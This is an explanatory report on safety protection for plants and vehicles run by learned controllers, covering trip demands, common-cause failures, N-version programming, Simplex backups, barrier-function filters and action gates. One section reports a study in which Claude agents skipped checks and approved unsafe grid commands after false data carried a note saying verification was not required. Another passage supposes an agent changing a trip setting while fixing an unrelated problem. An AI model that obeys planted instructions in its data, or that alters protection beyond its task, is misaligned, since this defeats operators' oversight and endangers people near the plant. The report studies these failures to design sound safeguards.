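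A trial with no demands proves much less. If no demand occurs in *t* years, the trial rules out only rates above about 3/*t* a year, with 95 per cent confidence. A month without a demand is consistent with up to 36 a year. The three-day trial on the research factory's heating network could have ruled out only rates above about one a day. Showing that *s* is below 0.001 is harder still, because it would take about 3,000 demands without a miss. No plant should face that many in service, so most would have to come from simulation, which may leave out the same cases as the designers did.

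### What happens when controllers train with protection

The available measurements come mainly from robots and simulations. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a learned controller that moved a simulated robot arm near a person, while a separate safety system could stop the arm. The safety system intervened in up to 7.5 per cent of the controller's steps early in training and in 2.5 per cent later. When the researchers added a check that changed risky commands beforehand, the rate fell to about 0.25 per cent.

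These rates do not transfer to a chemical vessel, which does not share its space with a moving person, but even a small percentage can amount to a large *D*. A controller that issues a command every five minutes issues about 105,000 a year, so an intervention rate of 0.25 per cent would mean about 260 interventions a year.

Training can also make a controller depend on its protection. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight. A safety filter, a type of action gate, corrected unsafe commands, and each correction reduced the controller's score in training. When this penalty was light, the finished controller scored about 213 out of 250 with the filter on and only 11 with it off. When the penalty was 100 times heavier, it scored about 211 either way, though the results without the filter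 varied widely.

The lightly penalised controller had learned to rely on the filter in normal flight. If the filter failed unnoticed, the controller would probably break its limits almost at once. The heavier penalty reduced this dependence, but every controller still broke some limits with the filter off. The filter also made training safer, with the drone breaking its limits in 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent in ordinary training without penalties.

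The right penalty for interventions is hard to find. In one of Thumm and colleagues' navigation tasks, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on interventions, while a penalty of 0.1 made the controller avoid them but do worse at the task. Training alone may also reduce interventions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a learned driving controller heavily at first and less as training went on.

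Theoretical work covers performance more than demands on the protection layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, prove a related result for competing robots, provided that the filters leave every safe command unchanged. Both results concern the commands that take effect after filtering, so a controller could satisfy them while continually proposing unsafe commands and relying on the filter to correct them.

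Penalising interventions discourages only the dangers that the protection detects. In the navigation task where Thumm and colleagues tried the two penalties, the safety system prevented collisions but not wrong button presses, and controllers running behind it still pressed wrong buttons. On the vessel, a penalty might cut demands from 52 to 5.2 a year while steering the controller towards conditions the trip can't detect. If that raised *s* from 0.001 to 0.01, *sD* would still be 0.052. None of these experiments estimates how likely this is on a real plant.

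### What each trip costs

Even a trip that works perfectly disrupts operations. If a plant trips once a week and each trip stops production for six hours, it loses 13 days a year. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, in which a liquid flows through tubes inside a furnace. If the flow drops, a trip puts out the flame to keep the tubes from overheating. The crew must then purge the furnace and relight it, and meanwhile the product may fall below specification or a whole distillation column may need restarting. Stopping and restarting also wears equipment. For robots, Thumm and colleagues mention abrupt braking and long recovery times.

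Restarting is also dangerous because unburnt gas in a furnace can explode when the burner is lit. Suppose each restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion. Weekly trips would add 0.005 explosions a year, five times the vessel's original hazard rate of 0.001.

A trip can also place a demand on protection elsewhere. Some of the 22 yearly demands on King's drum came from compressor trips and from a trip valve that closed needlessly. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a refinery where losing the steam supply could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns. IEC therefore requires designers to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare.

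A milder response can avoid some of these costs. Kenexis reports that some companies delay tripping the heater, because the tubes can usually survive without flow for many minutes or longer. In the meantime, the control system turns the burner down to a minimum flame. If the flow returns, the crew doesn't have to purge and relight the heater. The turndown counts as a layer only if it is independent of whatever caused the problem. If a failed flow sensor was the cause, for example, the turndown can't rely on that sensor. If a learned controller runs the burner, the turndown would also have to work when that controller is wrong.

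IEC also requires designers to set a maximum rate of spurious trips. Trips that a learned controller causes by reaching a real limit are correct, so even 52 of them a year would not count toward that maximum. The plant's owner would need a separate limit on demands.

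## Keeping protection independent of the controller

Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate layers gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. If control of the pressurised vessel fails every ten years and the trip misses 1 demand in 100, a control failure should get past the trip about once in 1,000 years. But if the control loop and the trip read the same pressure sensor, and it sticks at a low reading, the controller adds heat and the trip does not act. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or error defeats two or more supposedly separate layers.

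### What control and protection can share

Two systems in separate cabinets can still have a good deal in common:

| What they share | How one problem can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Sensors | A blocked pipe hides the rising pressure from the controller and the trip |
| Power supply | A power failure stops both, which is dangerous if the trip needs power to act |
| Network | An intruder who reaches the controller can also reach the trip's settings |
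| Software | Both computers run the same faulty code |
| Models | Engineers train the controller and choose the setting with one simulation, which understates how fast pressure rises |
| Records | A drawing assigns a sensor to the wrong vessel, and both systems rely on the drawing |
| Designers | One team overlooks the same hazard twice |
| Maintenance staff | A technician miscalibrates both sensors in the same way |

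Models and records matter more when the controller is learned, because its behaviour comes from data and simulation. Some learned systems also predict what a command will do and judge whether the command is safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared data and shared internal representations can make the prediction and the judgment fail together.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

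Suppose two devices each miss 1 per cent of demands. If they fail independently, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each device's failures have a cause that disables both. With *p* as the probability that one device fails and *β* as the shared fraction,

probability that both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The shared failures contribute 0.05 per cent and the independent ones about 0.009 per cent. The total is about 0.06 per cent, six times the figure for independent devices. Adding more devices with the same shared weakness hardly helps:

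| Devices | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.059% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.050% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.050% |

Assuming that devices fail independently is more misleading when the devices are more reliable. If each of two devices misses only 0.1 per cent of demands, both miss the same demand about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

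The shared fraction is hard to measure, because testing each device alone gives the same 1 per cent miss rate whether or not the failures overlap. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two devices jointly miss no more than 0.01 per cent of demands, engineers would need about 30,000 demands without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

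Sharing a component between the controller and its protection is worse than sharing one between two trips, because a fault in that component both disables the protection and creates the demand for it. If 5 per cent of the vessel's control failures come from a sensor that the trip also uses, the trip fails to stop any of them, and they add 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 events a year. The other control failures add 0.095 × 0.01, or about 0.001. The total is about 0.006 a year, instead of 0.001 without the shared sensor.

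### The rules for reactors and process plants

General Design Criterion 24, part of the US licensing rules for nuclear reactors, allows control and protection systems to share some components. If a shared component fails or is out of service, or if a control component fails, the remaining protection must still meet all its own requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. Connections between the two systems must not significantly impair safety.

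A reactor might trip when any two of its three pressure sensors report high pressure, with one of the three also feeding the controller. If that shared sensor fails at a low reading, the controller raises the pressure, and the reactor trips only if both of the other sensors work. With a fourth sensor, the reactor could still trip after a second failure. The rule exists because the shared sensor's failure has already caused the emergency, so the spare capacity has to cover a further failure.

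IEEE 603, a standard for reactor safety systems, requires independence between the redundant parts of a safety system and between that system and everything else. Its 2018 edition also requires designers to address common-cause failure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guide to that edition, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), explains that separate wiring and power are no longer enough once digital systems exchange data, because a fault can travel along the data link. The complexity of the systems also makes such hazards harder to find. Under the draft, the same inputs should always produce the same outputs, which would rule out a language model with randomness in its output.

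Redundant digital channels often run the same program, so one programming error can disable them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that designers often add a diverse actuation system, a second system of a different design that can also start the protective action. Practice differs on whether this backup may be programmable.

In the process industries, the IEC safety standard requires designers to assess whether one cause could disable several protection layers, or a protection layer and the control system. If the control system does not meet the standard, it must be separate enough from the protection system not to compromise it. If a device's failure would require the protection system to act, the two systems may share that device only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

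In guidance published with the standard, IEC (2003) gives the example of a tank whose controller and high-level trip share one level sensor. If the sensor reads below the true level, the controller opens the inlet valve and the trip does not activate. According to the guidance, sharing a sensor or valve is difficult to justify in practice even at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. If both systems use the same valve, the safety system should cut the power at the valve itself so that its action overrides the controller's.

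The guidance gives several reasons for separation besides preventing shared failures. Engineers can change the control system more freely, since it doesn't have to meet the stricter rules for protection. They can also check the safety system more easily and restrict access to the control system less tightly. If a learned controller's program also contained the trip, every retraining would reopen the safety assessment.

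A separate protection system can still send information to the control system, provided it does not depend on anything the control system does. IEC suggests copying the safety sensors' readings to the control system through isolators, which stop a fault from travelling back. The controller can then use the middle of three readings, so that one bad sensor is less likely to create a demand on the protection system.

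The guidance also distinguishes identical from diverse separation. Two copies of the same equipment guard against random breakdowns, and staff are less likely to make mistakes with equipment they know. But both copies can have the same design error, as Chile's two circuits may have had in 2025. Different technologies reduce that risk, though not always by much. Pressure sensors from two manufacturers can still clog at the same time if both connect to the vessel through the same type of narrow pipe.

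### Programs that fail together

Diverse designs help only if different designers make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, a well-known 1986 paper by Knight and Leveson, tested whether they do. In multi-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each answer.

Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255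 tests, and in two of those eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited precision. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0 or 180 degrees but not both. Students at both universities made these mistakes, which Knight and Leveson attribute to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods rather than to the specification.

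Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the technique, and three of his former students criticized the result for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote their objections that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the students who wrote them had followed no rigorous method. The critics also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

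Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no statistical test of independence in the critics' work. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics had meanwhile tested 20 programs and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, although their reply gives the critics' case only in selected quotations. They also claimed less than some readers assumed. They had shown that independence failed for one problem, and they did not conclude that voting was useless.

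In their own figures, single programs failed in 0.07 per cent of tests on average, and groups of three that voted failed in about 0.004 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in about 0.0001 per cent. Voting therefore removed most failures, but about 40 times as many remained as expected with independent failures.

AI now makes it easy to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, five programming tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests.

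| Over a million tests | 27 student programs | 48 AI-written programs |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests in which two or more should fail, if independent | About 126 | 115 |
| Tests in which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs that vote | About 40 | 131 |

The AI-written programs failed less often individually than the students' programs, but voting cut their average number of failures only threefold, compared with about 17-fold for the students'. Joint failures among the AI-written programs were 3.7 times the number expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio is lower than the students', but misleadingly so, because one very poor program accounts for most of the expected joint failures. The 17 programs written in Rust had 419 joint failures, compared with five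 expected under independence.

Many of the AI-written programs contained the same geometric error. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Changing the programming language or the tool often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

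Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain they would have given if they had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

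These studies measured errors in code, so they are only indirect evidence about AI systems that judge commands. They still suggest that a second copy of the controller's model would make a poor action gate. A different model would be better, though both models would be wrong together more often than multiplying their error rates implies.

### A safety system within reach of the network

Separate safety computers can also be vulnerable through a network. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), by the 61508 Association, a British industry group, describes a range of designs. In the oldest, control and safety have separate networks and workstations, and often different suppliers. In newer ones, the two sets of computers share a network and sometimes the workstation engineers use to program them. A few plants run both functions on one computer. The association warns that cybersecurity risks increase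 as control and safety become more integrated.

In 2017, attackers moved through the networks of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there they installed malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety system. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 alleges that the software was meant to stop the safety system from working properly. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the plant down twice. The investigation of the shutdowns exposed the attack.

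The plant was safe partly because the controllers were well designed and tripped on an internal fault, and partly because the attackers happened to make a mistake. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes.

Multiplying failure probabilities is of little use for estimating the risk of such an attack. A random control failure rarely coincides with a broken trip, but an intruder who controls both systems can disable the trip first and then create the demand. The shared fraction in the formula is then close to 100 per cent. Current rules take more account of this risk. The 2016 edition of the process standard, which IEC (2026) now sells, requires a cybersecurity assessment of the safety system. NRC accepts a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction as a way to block unauthorised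 access.

A one-way device also protects against mistakes. An AI agent with access to the engineers' workstation could change a trip setting while trying to fix an unrelated problem. If the workstation is on a network the agent cannot reach, protection does not depend on the agent's judgment or the wording of its instructions.

### When the agent and its gate use the same measurements

Protection can fail together with the controller if both rely on the same false information, even if they have separate computers, power supplies and networks. In November 2026, Xia's *Agreement Is Not Assurance* tested this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar plants. Solar output raises the local voltage, so the grid's operator sometimes caps that output. In the study, an AI agent or another program asks to lift some of the caps. An action gate calculates the resulting voltages and approves the request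 only if none exceeds 105 per cent of the normal value.

The calculation starts from the same estimate of the grid's present state that the agent uses. The estimate combines readings from a few of the grid company's own sensors, reports that the solar plants send through cloud services, demand forecasts, and records of how the network is connected. Xia used a separate, hidden simulation as the true grid and judged every decision against it.

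The 1,654 test cases were deliberately hard. Unsafe requests would have raised the highest voltage to between 105.05 and 106.5 per cent, and safe ones to between 104 and 104.95 per cent. With accurate data, the gate approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests and refused 3 per cent of safe ones. Xia then falsified the solar plants' reports. The gate checks for bad data by testing whether measurements contradict one another, and these tests usually missed the false reports.

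| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false data | Safe requests refused, accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Same data as the agent, with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same gate with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same gate with a 1% margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar plants for their voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares independent meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates from independent meters | 3.2% | 21% |
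| Recalculates and makes a small trial change | 3.1% | 22% |

Wider margins cause the operator to reject safe requests every day, and an attacker who knows the margin can still satisfy it by making the false voltages low enough. Querying the solar plants again did not help because the attacker controlled the second response too.

The better gates read up to four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter. For each meter, the gate checks whether

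meter reading + predicted rise ≤ limit.

Suppose the estimated voltage at a point on the grid is 103 per cent of normal and the request would raise it by 1.5 points. The original gate calculates 104.5 per cent and approves. If the meter there reads 104, the new gate calculates 105.5 and refuses. Simply comparing the meter reading with the estimate worked less well, because a meter with an error of about 0.3 per cent can't reveal a small falsification, and even a small one matters when the true voltage is close to the limit.

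The most protective gate also first tried lifting the caps by a quarter or half of the requested amount and compared the grid's response with the prediction. This helped little against false reports but more against faulty records, which distort the prediction.

Refusing 22 per cent of safe requests would be a serious drawback in ordinary operation, but every safe request in the study was within 1 per cent of the limit, and most of those refused were much closer. Without the trial change, the gate refused 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit but only 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent away. On a grid where most requests are far from the limit, the overall refusal rate should be much lower.

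The meters also helped more in a direct check than as part of the estimate. When Xia fed the same four readings into the estimate, they were weighed against the false reports and corrected only about a sixth of the error. With both methods tuned to refuse the same share of safe requests, the improved estimate let through 32 per cent of unsafe ones, compared with 8 per cent for the direct check. Giving the solar plants' reports much less weight reduced the 32 per cent to about 10, but the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust.

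Xia next designed attacks against the new gate. The predicted rise still depended on what the solar plants reported, and attacks that exploited this got 87 per cent of unsafe requests through. Xia then changed the gate to calculate the rise from the operator's own commands. Attacks adapted to the corrected gate got 20 per cent through, compared with 11 per cent for attacks designed for the original gate on the same new cases. Few of the successes were severe, and 1.7 per cent of requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent got through. The attacker searched a limited set of methods, so other attacks could get more than 20 per cent through.

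Errors that no attacker had caused were harder to remove. A local grid has three sets of conductors, called phases, and records show which phase each solar plant and meter uses. When the records listed the wrong phase for a solar plant, the original gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests and the new one approved 12 per cent. The meters measured the voltage correctly, but the gate used the same faulty records to interpret their readings.

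### What the Claude models checked

Xia also tested whether AI agents would make the same mistake as the original gate. Three of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, handled requests using tools that included the independent meters, with each tool's output labelled by source. A simple script that relied on the estimate carried out every unsafe request when the data were false.

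The models did much better with no gate and no instructions to check. They read the meters in 89 to 100 per cent of runs, detected readings above the estimate, and reduced, refused or escalated the request. None of the 174 unsafe requests with false data led to a violation.

This caution was easy to weaken. When the data included a note that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places. Opus was unaffected. With faulty phase records, Haiku committed four violations, Sonnet one and Opus none, in 23 unsafe requests each. Adding the checking procedure to their instructions changed the counts to one for Haiku, four for Sonnet and two for Opus, which is no clear improvement in so small a sample.

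An enforced gate, which applied the checks whatever the agent decided, removed seven violations and added none over 330 paired runs. It prevented every violation that followed the misleading note, but one that came from faulty phase records remained. The gate held back at most 4 percentage points of the solar output that could safely have been released. The agents' own caution held back more, since they released 68 to 76 per cent of that output without a gate, while the trusting script released 96 per cent with one.

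In a second trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate's checker as a tool. Using it was voluntary in half the runs and mandatory in the rest, where the grid carried out only commands that the checker had approved. When it was voluntary, Haiku used the checker in 93 per cent of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it mandatory did not reduce violations, which went from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, out of 164 unsafe cases each. Neither increase was statistically significant.

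The requirement added little because the agents were already using the checker. Almost all the violations came from commands that the checker had wrongly approved, mostly because of faulty phase records, and requiring an agent to consult a checker cannot correct the checker's mistakes.

Enforcement still matters in case a controller stops checking. A script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when checking was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, though under mandatory checking it also released no solar output because it never obtained an approval. The two models tested were careful, but that doesn't show that their successors will be. The trials also covered only one simulated grid and one family of models, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' behaviour.

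### Separate evidence

Protection therefore also needs independent evidence. For each measurement, record and prediction that protection uses, engineers need to ask where it came from and who or what could change it. Two displays that take their figures from one database count as one source, as do two sensors calibrated against the same faulty instrument.

The boiler's pressure switch does well on this test because it measures steam pressure directly and needs no prediction. An action gate has more inputs that could be wrong. When its decision depends on a model of the plant, engineers can check the model by making a small, safe, reversible change and comparing the result with the model's prediction.

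The right second source depends on which failure engineers want to guard against. On Xia's grid, the solar plants' reports were useful for detecting an error in the records, but worthless once an attacker controlled the reports. The customers' meters exposed the attacker's false voltages but depended on the same phase records as the gate. To guard against both problems, the grid company would have to keep the meters and send someone to check which phase each one is connected to.

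## Backup controllers and checks on each command

When a machine can't stop safely, such as an aircraft in flight, protection has to keep controlling it, usually through a backup controller. When stopping is safe but expensive, as it can be with a boiler, engineers may instead use an action gate, which corrects one command and leaves the process running. Engineers call both approaches runtime assurance because the safety check happens while the machine is operating.

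### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design with a backup controller is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that engineers could safely upgrade the software of a running control system. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller calculates a command of its own.
3. A monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would lead to.
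4. A switch sends one of the two commands to the machine.

Like the car speeding towards a wall, a machine can be within its limits and already unable to stop. The monitor therefore checks whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from the predicted state. Let R be the set of all states from which it could, and let F(x, u) be the state that follows when the machine is in state x and carries out command u. The switching rule is:

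if F(x, u) is in R, send the learned controller's command u; otherwise, send the backup's command.

This works only if the backup's command leads from every state in R to another state in R. A machine that starts in R then never leaves it, because at each step it carries out either a command that the monitor has found will keep it in R or a backup command, which also keeps it there. This holds regardless of how the learned controller chose its command.

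Engineers can calculate R in advance as a formula, or they can have the monitor simulate the backup controller at every step to check whether it reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Hobbs and colleagues explain that formulas for complicated machines tend to leave out many safe states, so the backup takes over too early. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

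### A braking vehicle

Consider an automated vehicle that is travelling towards an obstacle at 20 metres per second (m/s). It can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks a new command every 0.5 seconds. The backup controller always brakes fully. From a speed *v*, the vehicle needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so R contains the states in which the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies

d ≥ v² / 10.

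The vehicle is 52 metres away. If it follows the learned controller's command to hold speed, it will travel 10 metres before the next check and then need 40 metres to stop. The total of 50 metres is less than 52, so the monitor allows the command.

If the controller asks to accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle will cover

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres

and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop. The total is about 54 metres, so the monitor refuses the command and the backup brakes.

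After accelerating for the half-second, the vehicle would still have been almost 42 metres from the obstacle, so a check for collisions during the next step would have allowed the command. But even with full braking from then on, the vehicle would have hit the obstacle at nearly 5 m/s.

### Handing control back

Once the backup controller has taken over, the system needs a rule for when to return control to the learned controller. The simplest rule is to return it as soon as the learned controller's command passes the check again. Hobbs and colleagues call a system that uses this rule unlatched.

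Suppose the vehicle holds its speed for one step and is now 42 metres from the obstacle. Holding that speed for another step would need 50 metres, so the backup controller brakes. If the learned controller keeps commanding the vehicle to hold its current speed, the backup controller brakes for 3.5 seconds, until the speed is down to 2.5 m/s. The monitor then approves one step at that speed and rejects the next, and the vehicle stops 0.75 metres from the obstacle. If the learned controller then commands acceleration, the monitor approves it for half a second before the backup controller brakes again.

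Engineers call this rapid switching "chatter". It wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. A latched system avoids it by keeping the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as the end of a fixed time, arrival at a particular position or a person's approval. The vehicle's monitor might require 10 metres to spare before it returns control. Full braking keeps the spare distance at 2 metres throughout, so the vehicle would stop and wait until the obstacle moved.

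A strict release condition reduces performance because the machine spends longer under the backup, which does the job less well. A loose one has a particular disadvantage with learned controllers, because the controller that took the machine to the edge of R is usually unchanged when it regains control. It may take the machine straight back there, and each return places another demand on the backup.

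### Storing a plan instead of proving the backup

The original Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe throughout the region R. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that there is no direct way to build one for many machines. Its design, Black-Box Simplex, instead checks the backup's plans during operation. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands that starts with the learned controller's command and ends with something the machine can safely do forever. The monitor simulates the sequence and stores it if every state is safe. If a later plan fails the check or arrives too late, the machine carries out the rest of the stored sequence.

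For the vehicle at 52 metres, the plan "hold speed for half a second, then brake to a stop" passes the check. Half a second later, no plan that begins by holding speed can pass, so the vehicle brakes, as the stored plan specifies. The learned controller regains control when a plan that begins with its command passes.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers produce, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe ones. A monitor could meet that condition by rejecting every new plan, so they also prove that the learned controller keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a way to stay safe, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

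In a simulation of 15 F-16 fighters crossing a circle, neural networks flying alone caused a collision. With stored backup plans, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and fell into a pattern resembling a roundabout. Aircraft can't stop in midair, but their plans can end with each one flying a circle that doesn't intersect the others. The proof depends on the monitor's simulation instead of the backup controller, so it is only as reliable as the simulation's model of the machine.

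### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

US Air Force F-16s have flown with a system of this type since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it levelled its wings and then pulled up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

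Hobbs and colleagues describe an activation from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

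The designers ranked their requirements in an order that may seem odd for a collision-avoidance system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

The system therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, or turn the system off. In protection engineering terms, the designers put security before dependability.

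During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it would then protect nobody. The designers therefore needed to measure what pilots would consider a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

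Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which also helped to develop it, gives an earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. Flying into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

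The record is good evidence that a simple backup can rescue a machine from a failing controller. It is weaker evidence about error rates, because the counts come from the developers and cover only successes. It also provides little evidence about how often such a system would have to take over from a learned controller, which might fly closer to its limits than a pilot would.

Auto GCAS needs only one manoeuvre because it guards against only one danger. When a system must stay within several limits, a manoeuvre that respects one may breach another. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. A system with separate backups might pull up first and cross the boundary. An integrated backup could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and verify.

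### Shields and barrier functions

Simplex replaces the whole command even when a small change would be enough. At 52 metres, it replaced a request to accelerate with full braking, although holding speed would have been safe.

A shield is an action gate that removes the unsafe commands from a list of options. The controller then chooses from the rest, or the shield substitutes a safe command close to the one it refused. If the vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s², hold speed or brake at 5 m/s², and only acceleration is unsafe, the shield removes that option and the vehicle can still hold speed. Shields suit decisions with separate options, such as whether to connect or disconnect a power line.

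For commands that vary continuously, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a formula, h, that is positive inside a safe set like R, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the vehicle, h can be the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v² / 10.

The machine may approach the edge, but it must approach more slowly as it gets closer. The condition is

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under the command. The designers choose α, a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. At the edge, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so h cannot fall any further.

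The filter then picks the command u that satisfies the condition and is closest to the requested command u_req:

minimise (u − u_req)², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

If there are several commands, such as steering and braking, the filter adds up the squared changes to them. If the requested command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

In the vehicle's case, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and *v* changes at the rate u, the acceleration. This gives dh/dt = −v − vu/5. With the simple choice α(h) = kh, the condition becomes

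u ≤ 5 × (kh/v − 1).

At 52 metres and 20 m/s, h is 12. If *k* is 1 per second, the highest permitted value of u is 5 × (12/20 − 1) = −2, so the filter replaces the request to accelerate with braking at 2 m/s², much gentler than the backup's 5 m/s². *k* determines how early the filter acts. A vehicle holding 20 m/s starts to slow 80 metres from the obstacle if *k* is 0.5, 60 metres if it is 1, and 50 metres if it is 2.

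The formula assumes that the filter can adjust the command at every instant. With *k* at 2, it permits an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 52 metres. But if the vehicle keeps that up for the half-second until the next check, it will need 52.15 metres, which is 15 centimetres more than it has. A filter that runs in steps needs a margin to cover the time between them.

Finding a suitable h is usually the hard part, because some command within the machine's real limits must always satisfy the condition. For the vehicle, h must depend on speed as well as distance, because distance changes at a rate of −v and no command can change the speed instantly. For a machine with hundreds of variables, there may be no obvious formula for h.

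### A shield on a simulated power grid

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield in a grid simulator. At each step, a learned controller could disconnect a line or do nothing. The shield simulated one step ahead and blocked any action that would load a line above 98 per cent of its limit, leaving the grid's settings unchanged. Malik also tested a two-level controller, in which a learned policy picks from a short menu of broad actions and a lower level carries them out.

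The hardest test was on a small grid that lost a line at the start of each run. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs:

| Small grid after a line outage | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Refusals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned controller with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

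The shield tripled the learned controller's survival time, but lines still reached 114 per cent of their limit. A likely reason is that the shield had no backup controller. When it rejected an action, no other action replaced it, which can leave a line overloaded after an outage. The shield also checked only one step ahead, so it did not test whether the grid could recover afterwards. Malik calls this short horizon a limitation, particularly where overloads spread with a delay.

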